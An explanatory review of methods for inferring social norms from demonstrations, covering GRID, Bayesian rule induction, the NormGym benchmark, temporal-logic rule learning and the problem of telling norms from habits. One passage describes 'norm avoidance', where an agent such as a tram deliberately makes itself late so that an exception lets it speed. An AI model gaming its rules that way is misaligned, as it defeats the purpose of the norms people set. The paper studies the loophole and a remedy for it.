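The main test measures transfer in a four-lane driving simulator. Three simulated drivers each prefer a different lane, but all earn reward for speed and lose it for crashing. A new agent trained only on GRID's general reward survived for 37.9 steps on average, compared with 33.0 for the demonstrators, 31.7 for behaviour cloning and 30.4 for adversarial IRL. The GRID agent also spread its time almost evenly over the lanes. Agents trained with the other two methods spent more than a third of their time in the middle of the three preferred lanes, as one would expect from averaging drivers with different preferences.

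The comparison isn't equal, because GRID received the reward each driver earned at every step, while the other methods saw only what the drivers did. Some of the six extra steps may come from that information rather than from the split. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reward for each demonstrator and suggest that IRL could supply it. But then each person's reward would have the ambiguities of IRL, and a potential that appeared in everyone's reward could be mistaken for a norm.

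The data also include violations and their penalties. To cover enough situations, Chang and colleagues recommend recording simulated agents throughout their training, including the early stage when they make many mistakes. When an agent steps on lava, the recording shows the penalty. People at work rarely provide such data, because competent people who respect a norm seldom violate it and nobody writes down the penalty for a violation.

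In a further test, the agents had to learn to prefer the fourth lane, which none of the demonstrators had preferred, and received no reward for speed or safety. The GRID agent still survived for 37.9 steps and spent 35% of the available time in the new lane, compared with 27% for behaviour cloning and 19% for adversarial IRL. However, an agent that started out as a specialist in the first lane reached 30%, and its score for speed and safety was 34.0 against GRID's 34.9, a gap smaller than the standard errors. Much of GRID's advantage over the other two methods may therefore come from avoiding a mixture of conflicting goals, which an engineer could also do by training an agent on demonstrations from one good driver.

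Adding a constant to GRID's general reward G and subtracting it from S leaves their total unchanged, but when someone combines G with a new task reward, the constant can make the new agent prolong its run or end it early. Chang and colleagues deal with this by rescaling G to lie between −1 and 1, but this also erases the strength of the norm. If the lawn and the path have the lowest and highest general rewards, rescaling changes the difference between them from 4.2 to 2. On an ordinary delivery, where the lawn saves 2, a softmax robot would then cross it half the time.

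### Assuming that everyone follows the same rules

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), learning agents assume that most others comply with a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. When someone passes up something they would have wanted, the agents consider a norm more likely, and evidence from different people counts towards the same norm.

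The learner starts with a list of possible rules and gives each a probability of 5%. After each action it sees, it updates every rule by Bayes' rule:

new probability of the rule ∝ probability of the action if the rule holds × old probability of the rule

The learner calculates how likely an action is under a rule by planning as if it were the other agent, with a penalty for breaking the rule, and assuming that the agent chooses by the softmax formula. It therefore has to know the other agents' goals. It accepts a rule and starts to follow it once the rule's probability reaches 95%.

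Three detours favour the rule "keep off lawns" by a factor of more than 400, as with the lawn without footprints. The starting odds are 1 to 19, so afterwards they are about 23 to 1, a probability of 96%. One crossing divides the odds by about 9. The learner treats three detours by one courier the same as one detour by each of three couriers, although three couriers would be better evidence against a personal habit.

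This is fast because the learner treats everyone as if they already knew the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each person believes about them.

The test takes place in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Three experienced agents follow five norms. One forbids taking apples from other agents' land, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps and considers 68 candidate rules.

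Recall is the share of the real norms that the newcomer accepts, and precision is the share of accepted rules that are real norms. With all five norms in force, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report these averages, from which we can estimate the numbers of rules in the last two columns:

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision | Real norms accepted | Other rules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
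| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The newcomer found most of the norms. The main exception was a duty to pay the cleaner, which was hard to fulfil. But the newcomer also accepted about nine rules that weren't among the norms in force, and watching for longer made this worse. The number of extra rules hardly depended on the number of norms. By the same estimate, it was about nine with one norm in force and eleven or twelve with two, three or four. Most of the extra rules therefore seem to come from the orchard and from what the agents wanted there.

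### Where the extra rules come from

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found in their runs that the newcomer often inferred a prohibition when the others avoided a state for a different reason. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. No agent followed such a rule. The river never got that dirty because the cleaners cleaned it regularly. The paper calls these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A robot that believed this one would stand still instead of cleaning the river when it most needed cleaning.

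A more varied group might have prevented some of these mistakes. The agents had different roles, but each earned the same reward for eating an apple, so the test hardly varied their goals, which the premise requires to differ.

The other cause is that many of the 68 rules overlap. Seven of them forbid moving when the river is dirty and differ only in how dirty it has to be. The newcomer updates each rule as if it were the only norm, so one piece of behaviour can raise the probability of several rules.

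In the courier example, suppose the candidate rules are "keep off lawns" and "keep off lawns that have a hedge", and all three detours were at houses with hedges. Updating the rules separately gives each a probability of 96%, so the learner accepts both. If the learner instead considers the rules together, and assumes that couriers would take the path 90% of the time under either rule or both, each rule has a probability of about 50%. The learner can be 98% sure that at least one of them holds, but it should wait for a house without a hedge before deciding which.

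There are about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations of 68 rules, too many to consider each one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest working out a belief about each rule separately and then combining these beliefs.

Some of the overlap is harmless. If cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, they must also clean it when it is more than 40% dirty, so a robot that accepts both rules behaves the same as one that accepts only the first. The newcomer would therefore do something pointless less often than a precision of 0.32 suggests. The overlap does cause harm in the case of hedges, because a robot that wrongly accepts the broader rule will make detours that nobody wants.

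Learners that assume norms are shared can also create new ones. In another experiment, three learners started without any norms, and each assumed that the others were following some. They tried rules they were unsure of, took each other's attempts as evidence, and often converged on the same rules. Many of these rules served no purpose, such as not moving while facing east. A group of robots that learn from each other could end up with similar rules even if no person had followed them.

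### What else people have in common

GRID's general reward for driving increases with speed. Chang and colleagues don't regard this as a mistake, because they want the general reward to capture competence and safety as well as norms. But for an engineer looking for norms, a preference for speed is part of the drivers' goals. It ended up in the general reward only because all three drivers had it. A robot that treated it as a norm would hurry on errands with no deadline.

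Physical conditions have the same effect. One of the paper's examples is a slippery patch of floor that everyone in a building walks around, wherever they are going. A robot with good grip has no reason to avoid it, and nobody would mind if it drove across. Similarly, the travellers in the grid world of Shah, Lisowska and colleagues stayed out of the water because the simulator didn't let them in, but the records would look the same if a rule had kept them out. Bicchieri's umbrellas are another example, since people carry them whatever their errand.

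Shared habits are harder to rule out than personal ones. In a restaurant that removed a table last year, all the waiters may still walk around the empty spot, whichever customers they are serving. Their habits have the same origin, so observing twelve waiters does not provide twelve independent pieces of evidence.

In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) split the reward in nearly the same way as GRID but give the parts the opposite meaning. They add a shared reward, which they call the task, to a separate reward for each style of doing it. They penalise large style rewards so that the shared reward explains as much of the behaviour as possible. In one experiment, ten people taught a robot arm to return a table tennis ball with a push, a slice or a topspin stroke. The shared reward averaged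 1.48 for successful returns and 1.28 for altered recordings in which the return failed. All ten people were trying to return the ball, so that goal was what their demonstrations had in common.

The goals and norms that people share depend on whom the engineer chooses to compare. Twenty couriers share the goal of making deliveries as well as any norm about lawns. If the engineer adds a gardener and a meter reader, the delivery goal is no longer common to everyone, but the wish to finish work on time still is.

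In other data, social behaviour varies instead. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, points out that driving records mix calm, cooperative and aggressive drivers. They all know how to steer and brake but differ in how they treat other people, so keeping only what they share would lose the courtesy. Koev lets the designer choose an angle that sets how much the car's effect on others counts relative to its own progress. At 0° only its own progress counts, and at 90° only its effect on others. Training then pulls the learned reward towards the chosen balance. This can produce a considerate car from mixed records, but the norm comes from the designer, not the drivers.

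The frequency of a behaviour is thus weak evidence of a norm on its own, but people's reactions can provide more evidence. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes methods that use frequency to tell individual norms from those of a society, and methods that distinguish norms people only display from norms they explicitly reinforce. It also lists detecting prohibitions that nobody enforces as a research question.

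*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models use enforcement to learn norms. A newcomer enters a simulated café or shop with an arbitrary hidden norm, such as which door to leave by. Breaking the norm is always physically possible, but anyone who breaks it gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm before a test in which it must complete its own task without breaking the norm. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of the test runs. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm.

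In one check, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional shared behaviour unrelated to the norm. No agent was ever punished for not sharing it. The model never mistook this behaviour for the norm, though it no longer scored perfectly on two of the eight. Visible punishment can apparently prevent the kind of mistake the orchard newcomer made.

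The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol continued to believe that it must keep its distance from agents of other groups while other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without punishment. In the orchard, by contrast, the newcomer inferred too much from what others did. A good learner would think a rule more likely after seeing three detours, and would drop the rule after seeing a few unpunished crossings.

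### Norms that bind only some people

The premise also fails when a norm doesn't apply to everyone. The residents can walk on their own lawn, and so can their gardener. If half the people in the records are residents with no penalty and half are couriers with a penalty of 4.2, the average penalty is 2.1, which is wrong for both groups. A method like GRID may do worse. Because the penalty differs between people, the method may put it in the specific part, and an engineer who keeps only the general part will then discard the norm along with the couriers' delivery goals.

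An engineer can handle this by recording each person's role in the state, so that one general rule can cover couriers on other people's lawns. But the engineer has to know which roles matter. Some norms in *NormGym* depend on an agent's shirt colour, for example by reserving certain doors or seats for one group. These belong to a family of norms about sharing out resources. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 30% of runs on this family, compared with 69% on norms about where agents may go. The family also includes other difficult rules, such as the order in which agents may take seats, so the dependence on groups may not be the only cause of the lower success rate.

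Dividing people by role also leaves fewer people to learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran a version of the orchard with six agents, two in each role, in which new agents replaced old ones. The prohibition against picking too many apples applied to everyone and passed to the next generation even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The duties of cleaners and farmers did not survive reliably even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. The agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps and sometimes abandoned a duty halfway, which left the next generation with even fewer examples.

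## Do explicit rules separate norms from goals better than a reward does?

Most of the methods so far represent a norm as a number, such as the courier's −4.2 for crossing a lawn. The newcomer in the orchard instead chose from a list of written rules, and some researchers think norm learning in general should work this way. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) argues that robots should infer norms as statements in a formal logic, because many norms depend on what happened earlier and the usual kind of reward depends only on the present state and action. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little) adds that an agent with only a reward has no principle it could cite to justify an action.

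The case for rewards is that many norms are matters of degree and nobody has written most of them down. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues) uses one reward for the task and another for each norm. A network trained on demonstrations sets their weights, which add up to one and change with the situation. The paper's example is a robot waiter that has to get to the kitchen, serve guests who want a drink and keep clear of the others. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of guests, but the number of rewards grows linearly. If the engineer supplies the task reward, this is the additive model with weights that vary by context. But if the method has to learn all the rewards, the demonstrations don't show which one is the task reward.

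### A rule about new turf

Suppose a resident texts the courier to keep off some newly laid turf, and texts again a few weeks later when it has taken root. In *linear temporal logic*, the norm is:

G(keepOff → (¬onLawn U allClear))

keepOff is true when the message to keep off arrives, and allClear is true when the all-clear arrives. G means "now and at every later step", → means "if, then", ¬ means "not", and U means "until". So whenever a message to keep off arrives, the courier stays off the lawn until the all-clear. U also requires the all-clear to arrive eventually. Two other operators are X, which means "at the next step", and F, which means "now or at some later step".

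A reward that depends only on the courier's location can't express this rule, because on most days neither message arrives. To check the rule, a program translates it into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether a request is in force.

### Scoring a rule against behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed the method behind the 2018 paper. For each candidate rule, they calculate a *violation cost*, which is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from a record for the rest to satisfy the rule, with later steps counting for less. They then subtract the violation cost of an agent that acts at random, so a rule scores well if the demonstrators mostly obey it and a random agent often breaks it. They also favour rules with fewer symbols. A genetic algorithm generates candidate rules and keeps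 those that no other rule beats on both relative violation cost and number of symbols.

Each of the courier's deliveries counts as one step. She breaks the rule "never on the lawn" on 10% of deliveries, and a random agent breaks it on 50%. The rule therefore scores −0.4 per delivery, where lower is better.

A random agent is a poor baseline for finding norms because it has no goals. Even without a norm, the neighbour out for a stroll would cross the lawn on only 27% of her walks, because she slightly prefers the path. Against a random agent, the rule would score −0.23, and she would appear to follow it. An engineer who knows the task reward could instead compare each person with someone who has the same goals but no norms. The neighbour's score would then be zero. The courier's would be −0.78, because she would cross on 88% of deliveries if she cared only about time.

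The experiments in the 2017 paper show how easily a method for learning rules can return a goal instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave a simulated cleaning robot the rule to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. In all 20 runs, the method returned two formulas that describe the robot's goal, "the room is always clean" and "the room always becomes clean eventually". It never returned the original rule, because these shorter formulas explained the behaviour at least as well. The slower version of the method took about nine hours per run, and Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL would probably have found a suitable reward faster.

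*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to the case where the task is already known. The robot already has the rule "reach a charger and avoid lava". It has to learn from five demonstrations that it must dry off before charging if it has been in water. Each of the 930 candidate rules combines the known rule with a possible extra one. The method found the right rule in about 95 seconds.

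Their score measures how much more often the demonstrations satisfy a rule than random actions would. If all the demonstrations satisfy two rules, the one that random actions satisfy less often scores higher. With five demonstrations, a rule that random actions satisfy a quarter of the time is 32 times as probable as one they satisfy half the time. This preference for strict rules suits a teacher who picks demonstrations to convey a rule, as in this experiment. With a log of ordinary work, it could favour a rule that forbids places the courier merely had no reason to visit, such as the garden shed.

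The same paper shows how a learned reward can go wrong. In a grid without water, IRL produced a reward that led an agent safely round the lava to a charger. After the researchers removed one charging tile, the same reward sent the agent through the lava. An agent with the strict rule "never touch lava" would have stayed out of it, because no gain can outweigh a strict rule.

### The 2018 comparison

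Kasenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches on demonstrators who follow a rule and demonstrators who maximise a reward, but they ran only two of the four combinations:

| Method | Demonstrator follows a rule | Demonstrator maximises a reward |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | Wrong on 30 to 70% of steps in every trial | Assumed to work |
| Rule inference | Not run, but possible in principle | Often earned nearly as much as the demonstrator |

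The rule-following demonstrator was a simulated care robot that should give care only if the patient's last signal was consent. At each step, the patient had a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The state included the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care on the previous step. In each of 500 trials, IRL learned from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Kasenberg and colleagues didn't run rule inference on this norm because the formula is long and the search would have been slow.

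They attribute the failure of IRL to memory, since the right action depends on a past signal that the state doesn't record. But the state does record the robot's last action, so a robot could follow the norm perfectly by obeying each signal and otherwise repeating that action. A reward of 1 for the right action in each of the six states would produce this policy. The IRL algorithm instead learned a reward for each state that doesn't depend on the action taken there. Since the robot's actions don't affect which signal comes next, the advantage of giving care is then the same in every state. The robot always gives care, never gives it, or has no preference, and each of these is wrong about half the time, which fits the result. The experiment therefore shows the limits of a reward that depends only on the state, and one that also depended on the action might well have succeeded.

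The argument about memory still holds for norms like the one about new turf, where nothing in the courier's surroundings shows that a request is in force. An engineer can add this fact to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that knowing which facts to add is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". They concede that their method needs someone to supply the basic statements, such as keepOff. However, it learns what to remember about them, which is an advantage.

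Kasenberg and colleagues tested the reward-maximising demonstrators on 50 grids of 16 cells, with a random reward in each cell. Rule inference found formulas about which cells to visit, and an agent that followed them often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The result is encouraging for predicting behaviour, but the method failed to separate norms from goals, because it found rules even though these demonstrators had no norms.

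Scheutz and Little's method is faster, but it has the same problem. It treats an action as obligatory in a state if every demonstrator who reached that state took it. If demonstrators differed, all the actions they took are permitted, and any action nobody took is forbidden. Given 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets in a simulated supermarket, the method found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 states that mattered. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that these may just be the best actions.

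A second algorithm compares two complete shopping trips to find facts that changed between places both shoppers visited. It inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is a norm, and the other three are steps in the task.

The method is still useful for training. An agent restricted to the observed actions reached the baskets almost every time from the start, while an ordinary learner needed over 1,000 practice runs. IRL took about 50 hours on the same task and recovered a reward for reaching the baskets and a small penalty for each step, with no sign of a norm. The lack of a norm isn't surprising, since a lone shopper who wants to save time has no reason to walk into walls or shelves anyway.

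### Exceptions and second-best duties

An engineer can read a list of rules, show it to the residents and delete a mistake. Rules can also cover what an agent should do after it breaks another rule. For example, G(onLawn → F tellResident) requires a courier who has crossed the lawn to tell the resident. When a strict planner can't satisfy every rule, it has no reason to choose crossing the lawn and telling the resident over crossing it and saying nothing. Scheutz and Little describe earlier work from their group that solves this by giving each rule a weight. When rules conflict, the agent suspends those with the smallest total weight for the shortest time, so the duty to tell the resident still applies after the courier crosses the lawn.

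Adding weights makes explicit rules more like rewards. The violation cost is a sum of penalties, one for each skipped step, so a weighted rule is a reward on a state that includes the automaton's memory. The weights also have to be scaled against the task, as the courier's penalty did.

Exceptions are harder to learn. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis from March 2026, reviews more than 30 methods of *norm mining*, which extract norms from sources such as action logs, messages and contracts. Some treat a behaviour as a norm once it occurs often enough, and others calculate the odds that a candidate norm exists. The thesis criticises most existing systems for norm-following agents because they extract a norm without separating it from the context where it applies, so an engineer can't change the context and keep the norm.

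Its own algorithm, ARIA, takes a known norm and learns the exceptions as a graph of arguments that attack each other. An argument is accepted if every argument attacking it is rejected. For the courier, "the parcel is urgent" could attack "keep off the lawn", and "the turf is new" could attack "the parcel is urgent". She may then cross an ordinary lawn with an urgent parcel, but not a newly turfed lawn. ARIA adds attacks one at a time and searches for the graph that makes the fewest wrong predictions, breaking ties in favour of fewer attacks.

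On six standard datasets, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis and types of wine, ARIA was right 91.5% of the time on average, about as often as an ordinary classifier. In another test, one version of the graph predicted 98.4% of people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. None of the tests used records of people doing a task.

In a log of choices, an exception to a norm can also look the same as a case where something else outweighs the norm. If the courier usually crosses with urgent medicines, the residents may accept it, or she may be breaking the norm because the medicines matter more. ARIA would draw the same attack in both cases. A reward model can distinguish them if the task weight is known. When every minute counts three times as much, she crosses on 86% of deliveries if the penalty of 4.2 still applies, and on 99.8% if the norm is suspended.

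Exceptions also create a loophole, which the thesis calls *norm avoidance*. For example, a tram that may speed only when it is late could make itself late by waiting at a stop to pick up more passengers, and then speed. The proposed remedy ranks the agent's aims, putting avoiding violations first, avoiding the use of exceptions it brought about itself second, and pursuing reward last. The most elaborate version behaved as intended in all six test cases, while an agent that only maximised reward did so in one.

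### Matters of degree

A strict rule can't express how much a norm matters. A single penalty of 4.2 for crossing the lawn predicts how the courier's detours become rarer as each minute matters more. The closest simple rule is "keep off the lawn unless the parcel is urgent", but someone has to decide which parcels count as urgent. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no rules can't directly express a goal such as running as fast as possible, although an engineer can sometimes restate it as winning a race.

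A rule is also limited to facts the engineer has named. If the vocabulary has no word for urgency, the learner will treat the urgent crossings as noise or reject the norm.

### Which rules are on the list?

Explicit rules remove some of the ambiguity of rewards. Obeying a rule always carries zero penalty, which provides a fixed reference point, so a shaping potential assigned to a doorway cannot be absorbed into the rule's penalties. But this certainty comes from the form the engineer chose, and the choice of candidate rules brings back similar ambiguities.

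If the lawn and the path are the only two routes in the records, the rules "never on the lawn" and "always on the path" have the same violation cost. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's notation, the first has three symbols (G ¬ lawn) and the second has two (G path), so their method ranks the second higher. This is the earlier ambiguity between a penalty on the lawn and a bonus for the path. A robot following the second rule wouldn't use a parcel locker at the gate. The engineer could make the two rules equally long by adding a single symbol for "off the lawn" to the vocabulary, without changing how the courier behaves.

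Switching from a reward to explicit rules therefore moves the identification problem into the choice of vocabulary and candidate rules. The switch is still worthwhile because people can check rules more easily than numbers. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) describes a learner that keeps a probability for each candidate formula instead of choosing one. An engineer could show the most probable candidates to the residents, who would probably reject "always on the path" as soon as they read it. They would find it harder to notice a norm that is missing because the vocabulary can't express it.

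## Can a norm be told apart from a habit?

Most of the calculations about the courier assume that habit plays no part in her detours. But a default of taking the path 98.5% of the time explains the detours just as well as a norm does. This holds whatever numbers are chosen, because in the usual mathematical model a habit affects behaviour in exactly the same way as a reward.

### The cost of overriding a habit

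In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) model a habit as a default policy, π₀, with a penalty for departing from it. One of their examples is the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour. Most people have far more practice at reading than at naming colours, so they sometimes read out the word by mistake. They make fewer mistakes when a correct answer earns money, so a large enough reward can apparently outweigh a habit.

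In each state, the person chooses the policy π that maximises:

average reward − Σ π(a | s) × ln(π(a | s) ÷ π₀(a | s)), where the sum runs over every action a available in state s

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from the default. It is zero if the person follows the default. A courier with no norm and a default of 98.5% incurs an average penalty of 0.11 per delivery by lowering her use of the path to 90%, and saves 0.17 in walking time. Lowering it further would add more to the penalty than it would save in walking time. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the default to give every action some probability, since the penalty for taking an action with a default probability of zero would be infinite.

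The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the same quantity can be written as:

average of (reward + ln π₀(a | s)) + entropy of π

The entropy term is the bonus for mixing actions that produces the softmax demonstrator. A person with a reward r and a default π₀ therefore behaves exactly like a softmax demonstrator with no habits and a reward of r + ln π₀. In a longer task, the penalty for departing from the default applies at every step, so the equivalence also holds for whole sequences of actions. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a default as acting "like a shaping reward". Unlike potential shaping, however, a default changes behaviour.

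If the courier's default is to take the path 98.5% of the time, habit adds −0.02 to the reward for the path and −4.2 to the reward for the lawn, which to an engineer looks just like a rule against walking on lawns. A weaker default explains part of the residual. With a default of 80%, habit contributes ln 4 = 1.386 to the log-odds, which leaves 4.197 − 1.386 = 2.811 for the norm. Her deliveries fit both splits between habit and norm equally well.

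### Changing the task or the building

We can't tell whether the courier has a norm or a habit by watching how it delivers urgent parcels. A habit, modelled as a fixed default policy π₀, adds ln π₀ to the reward, and this term is the same for every task, as the normative reward is. So for any fixed habit, there is a normative reward that predicts the same behaviour in every task and building.

The reverse is also true within one building. For any normative reward, an engineer can work out what someone with that norm and no task would do, and use the result as a default. The logarithm of this default differs from the normative reward only by a potential, so the two predict the same behaviour as each other for any task. For the courier, this is the default of 98.5%.

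An engineer can tell a norm from a habit by changing the layout, if she assumes that norms concern places and habits concern movements. Suppose the path is on the left at the gate and the lawn is on the right, and a landscaper swaps them. A courier with a norm against being on the lawn starts turning right, and still crosses the grass on only 10% of deliveries. A courier with a habit of turning left now crosses it on 99.8%, because the habit and the shorter route both favour turning left. But the habit may be a response to the sight of paving, in which case the courier would follow the path to its new position. Some norms also concern movements, such as knocking before opening a door.

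People plan around their habits as well as their norms, so planning ahead is not enough to tell the two apart. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, point out that when people can choose between two versions of the Stroop task, they tend to avoid the one where the word and the ink colour conflict more often. Their model explains this as avoiding having to override a habit, but an observer could easily mistake it for a dislike of the situation itself.

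### Why habits carry over between tasks

The methods that compare tasks look for what stays the same when the goal changes. Unfortunately, researchers who study default policies look for habits in the same way. Galashov and colleagues train an agent and its default policy together, but hide information about the current goal from the default. The default then learns behaviour that is useful whatever the goal, such as how a simulated body walks. The shared reward that Glazer and colleagues learned from several tasks has the same mathematical role.

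Moskovitz and colleagues built a model in which a default network learns a simplified version of the agent's past behaviour, and a more flexible network overrides it when necessary. They trained the agent to go to whichever of two places was requested, and one was requested more often. The default network learned to ignore the request without anyone having to hide it. When they removed the flexible network, the agent always went to the place requested more often.

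Habits change with practice, however, so a detour that lasts for years although it wastes time is some evidence of a norm. Piray and Daw simulate habit learning by moving the default a small step towards what the agent actually does, for example 1% of the way each time. If the courier's default of 98.5% changed at this rate and no norm supported it, each lawn crossing would weaken it slightly, and after about 40 deliveries she would take the path only 55% of the time. A courier with a norm would take the path more and more often, because her detours would strengthen her default of taking it. The evidence is weak, because nobody knows the right step size for a courier, and she may also keep up the habit by using the path at houses where crossing the lawn saves no time.

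### Any behaviour fits any reward

The difficulty of telling a norm from a habit is a special case of a more general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes everything about how the person decides, such as biases, short-sightedness and habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) is the person's actual policy.

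Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is compatible with every policy. For any reward, there is a planner that outputs the person's observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can output whatever they do there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a robot then does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

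The proof is almost trivial, and the obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. The main contribution of the paper is to argue that this doesn't work. Imagine that the courier always takes the path. Three pairs are compatible with everything she does:

- She wants nothing, and her planner mechanically produces her actions.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action she actually takes and 0 for any other, and she always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
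- She gets a reward of −1 for each action she actually takes and 0 for any other, and she always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Neither explanation would help an engineer decide what a robot should copy, because the first assumes that everything she does is habit and the second assumes that she values every detail of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward, to produce the behaviour. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three pairs above add only a few lines to the program for the behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible. Reversing the sign of both a sensible reward and its planner also takes only a few extra lines, so it gives a pair of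 about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

They also argue that a sensible pair is longer than these three because it has to contain information about when people make mistakes. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of each such bias.

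### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible pair is longer, and this is the weakest step in the argument. Showing that a sensible pair is complicated doesn't show that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour, which must also be complicated. If brains combine wants with a way of pursuing them, describing that process may be the shortest way to reproduce people's behaviour.

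The argument also seems too strong, because it would rule out separating physical laws from starting conditions: a law that lists every event could explain the history of the universe. Yet physicists do separate them, partly because they can run experiments with different starting conditions. An observer of the courier can't vary her habit while keeping her norm fixed just by giving her new tasks. Preferring the simpler explanation also helps little in her case, because "a penalty of 4.2 for crossing lawns" is about as short as "a default of 98.5% for taking paths".

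In practice, researchers avoid the theorem by assuming a planner. Rawat and Rust say that economists and IRL researchers infer preferences by assuming that people are rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when such an assumption is wrong. They simulated people with biases such as optimism and short-sightedness, and inferred their rewards from their behaviour. Treating a biased person as a softmax demonstrator could give worse results than ignoring the demonstrations.

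A biased person could, however, reveal more than a rational one to an observer with the right model of the bias. In one test, a simulated driver had one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so watching it revealed almost nothing about which reward it had. Watching a driver who planned only three steps ahead removed about half of the observer's uncertainty. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, could often do better than one who used the softmax assumption.

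Knowing the type of bias helps when the bias leaves a distinctive pattern, but it isn't enough for a habit. An engineer who knows that the courier has a default policy, but not what it is, still can't tell that policy apart from a norm.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they decide that can't be learned from behaviour alone. These need not concern social norms. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong considers how many an algorithm would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases let the algorithm understand psychology papers and novels, from which it learns the rest. In his pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more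 than they resemble other biases, so the algorithm makes mistakes beyond its examples. Habits and norms may well pose this problem, since people follow both automatically and a familiar setting triggers both.

In a comment on the same post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since the two are often biased in different ways. This seems promising for habits, because a courier who takes the path out of habit probably wouldn't disapprove of a colleague who crossed the lawn. But the comparison assumes that approval is a better guide to norms than behaviour.

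### When the outcome loses its value

To separate a norm from a habit, an engineer needs to know what information a habit can't respond to. If the default policy has no access to some information, any behaviour that depends on it must come from somewhere else. Each of the following tests makes an assumption of this kind.

Psychologists have long used one such test, called *outcome devaluation*, to separate habits from actions that serve a current goal. The test is based on the assumption that a habit continues unchanged, at least at first, when its outcome loses its value. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food. Before the test, they had 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or a different one. The researchers then counted lever presses while the lever delivered no food, so the mice couldn't learn from the results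 of pressing it. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, which suggests they had been pressing to get it rather than out of habit.

The test is harder to use with people. Long training produces habits in rats, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to do the same in humans. In one earlier experiment that had succeeded, people trained for three days kept working for a food they no longer wanted, while people trained for one day did so less. Three later teams failed to replicate this effect of training. Two of them noticed that most participants kept responding after only one day of training, and concluded that the task must create habits very quickly.

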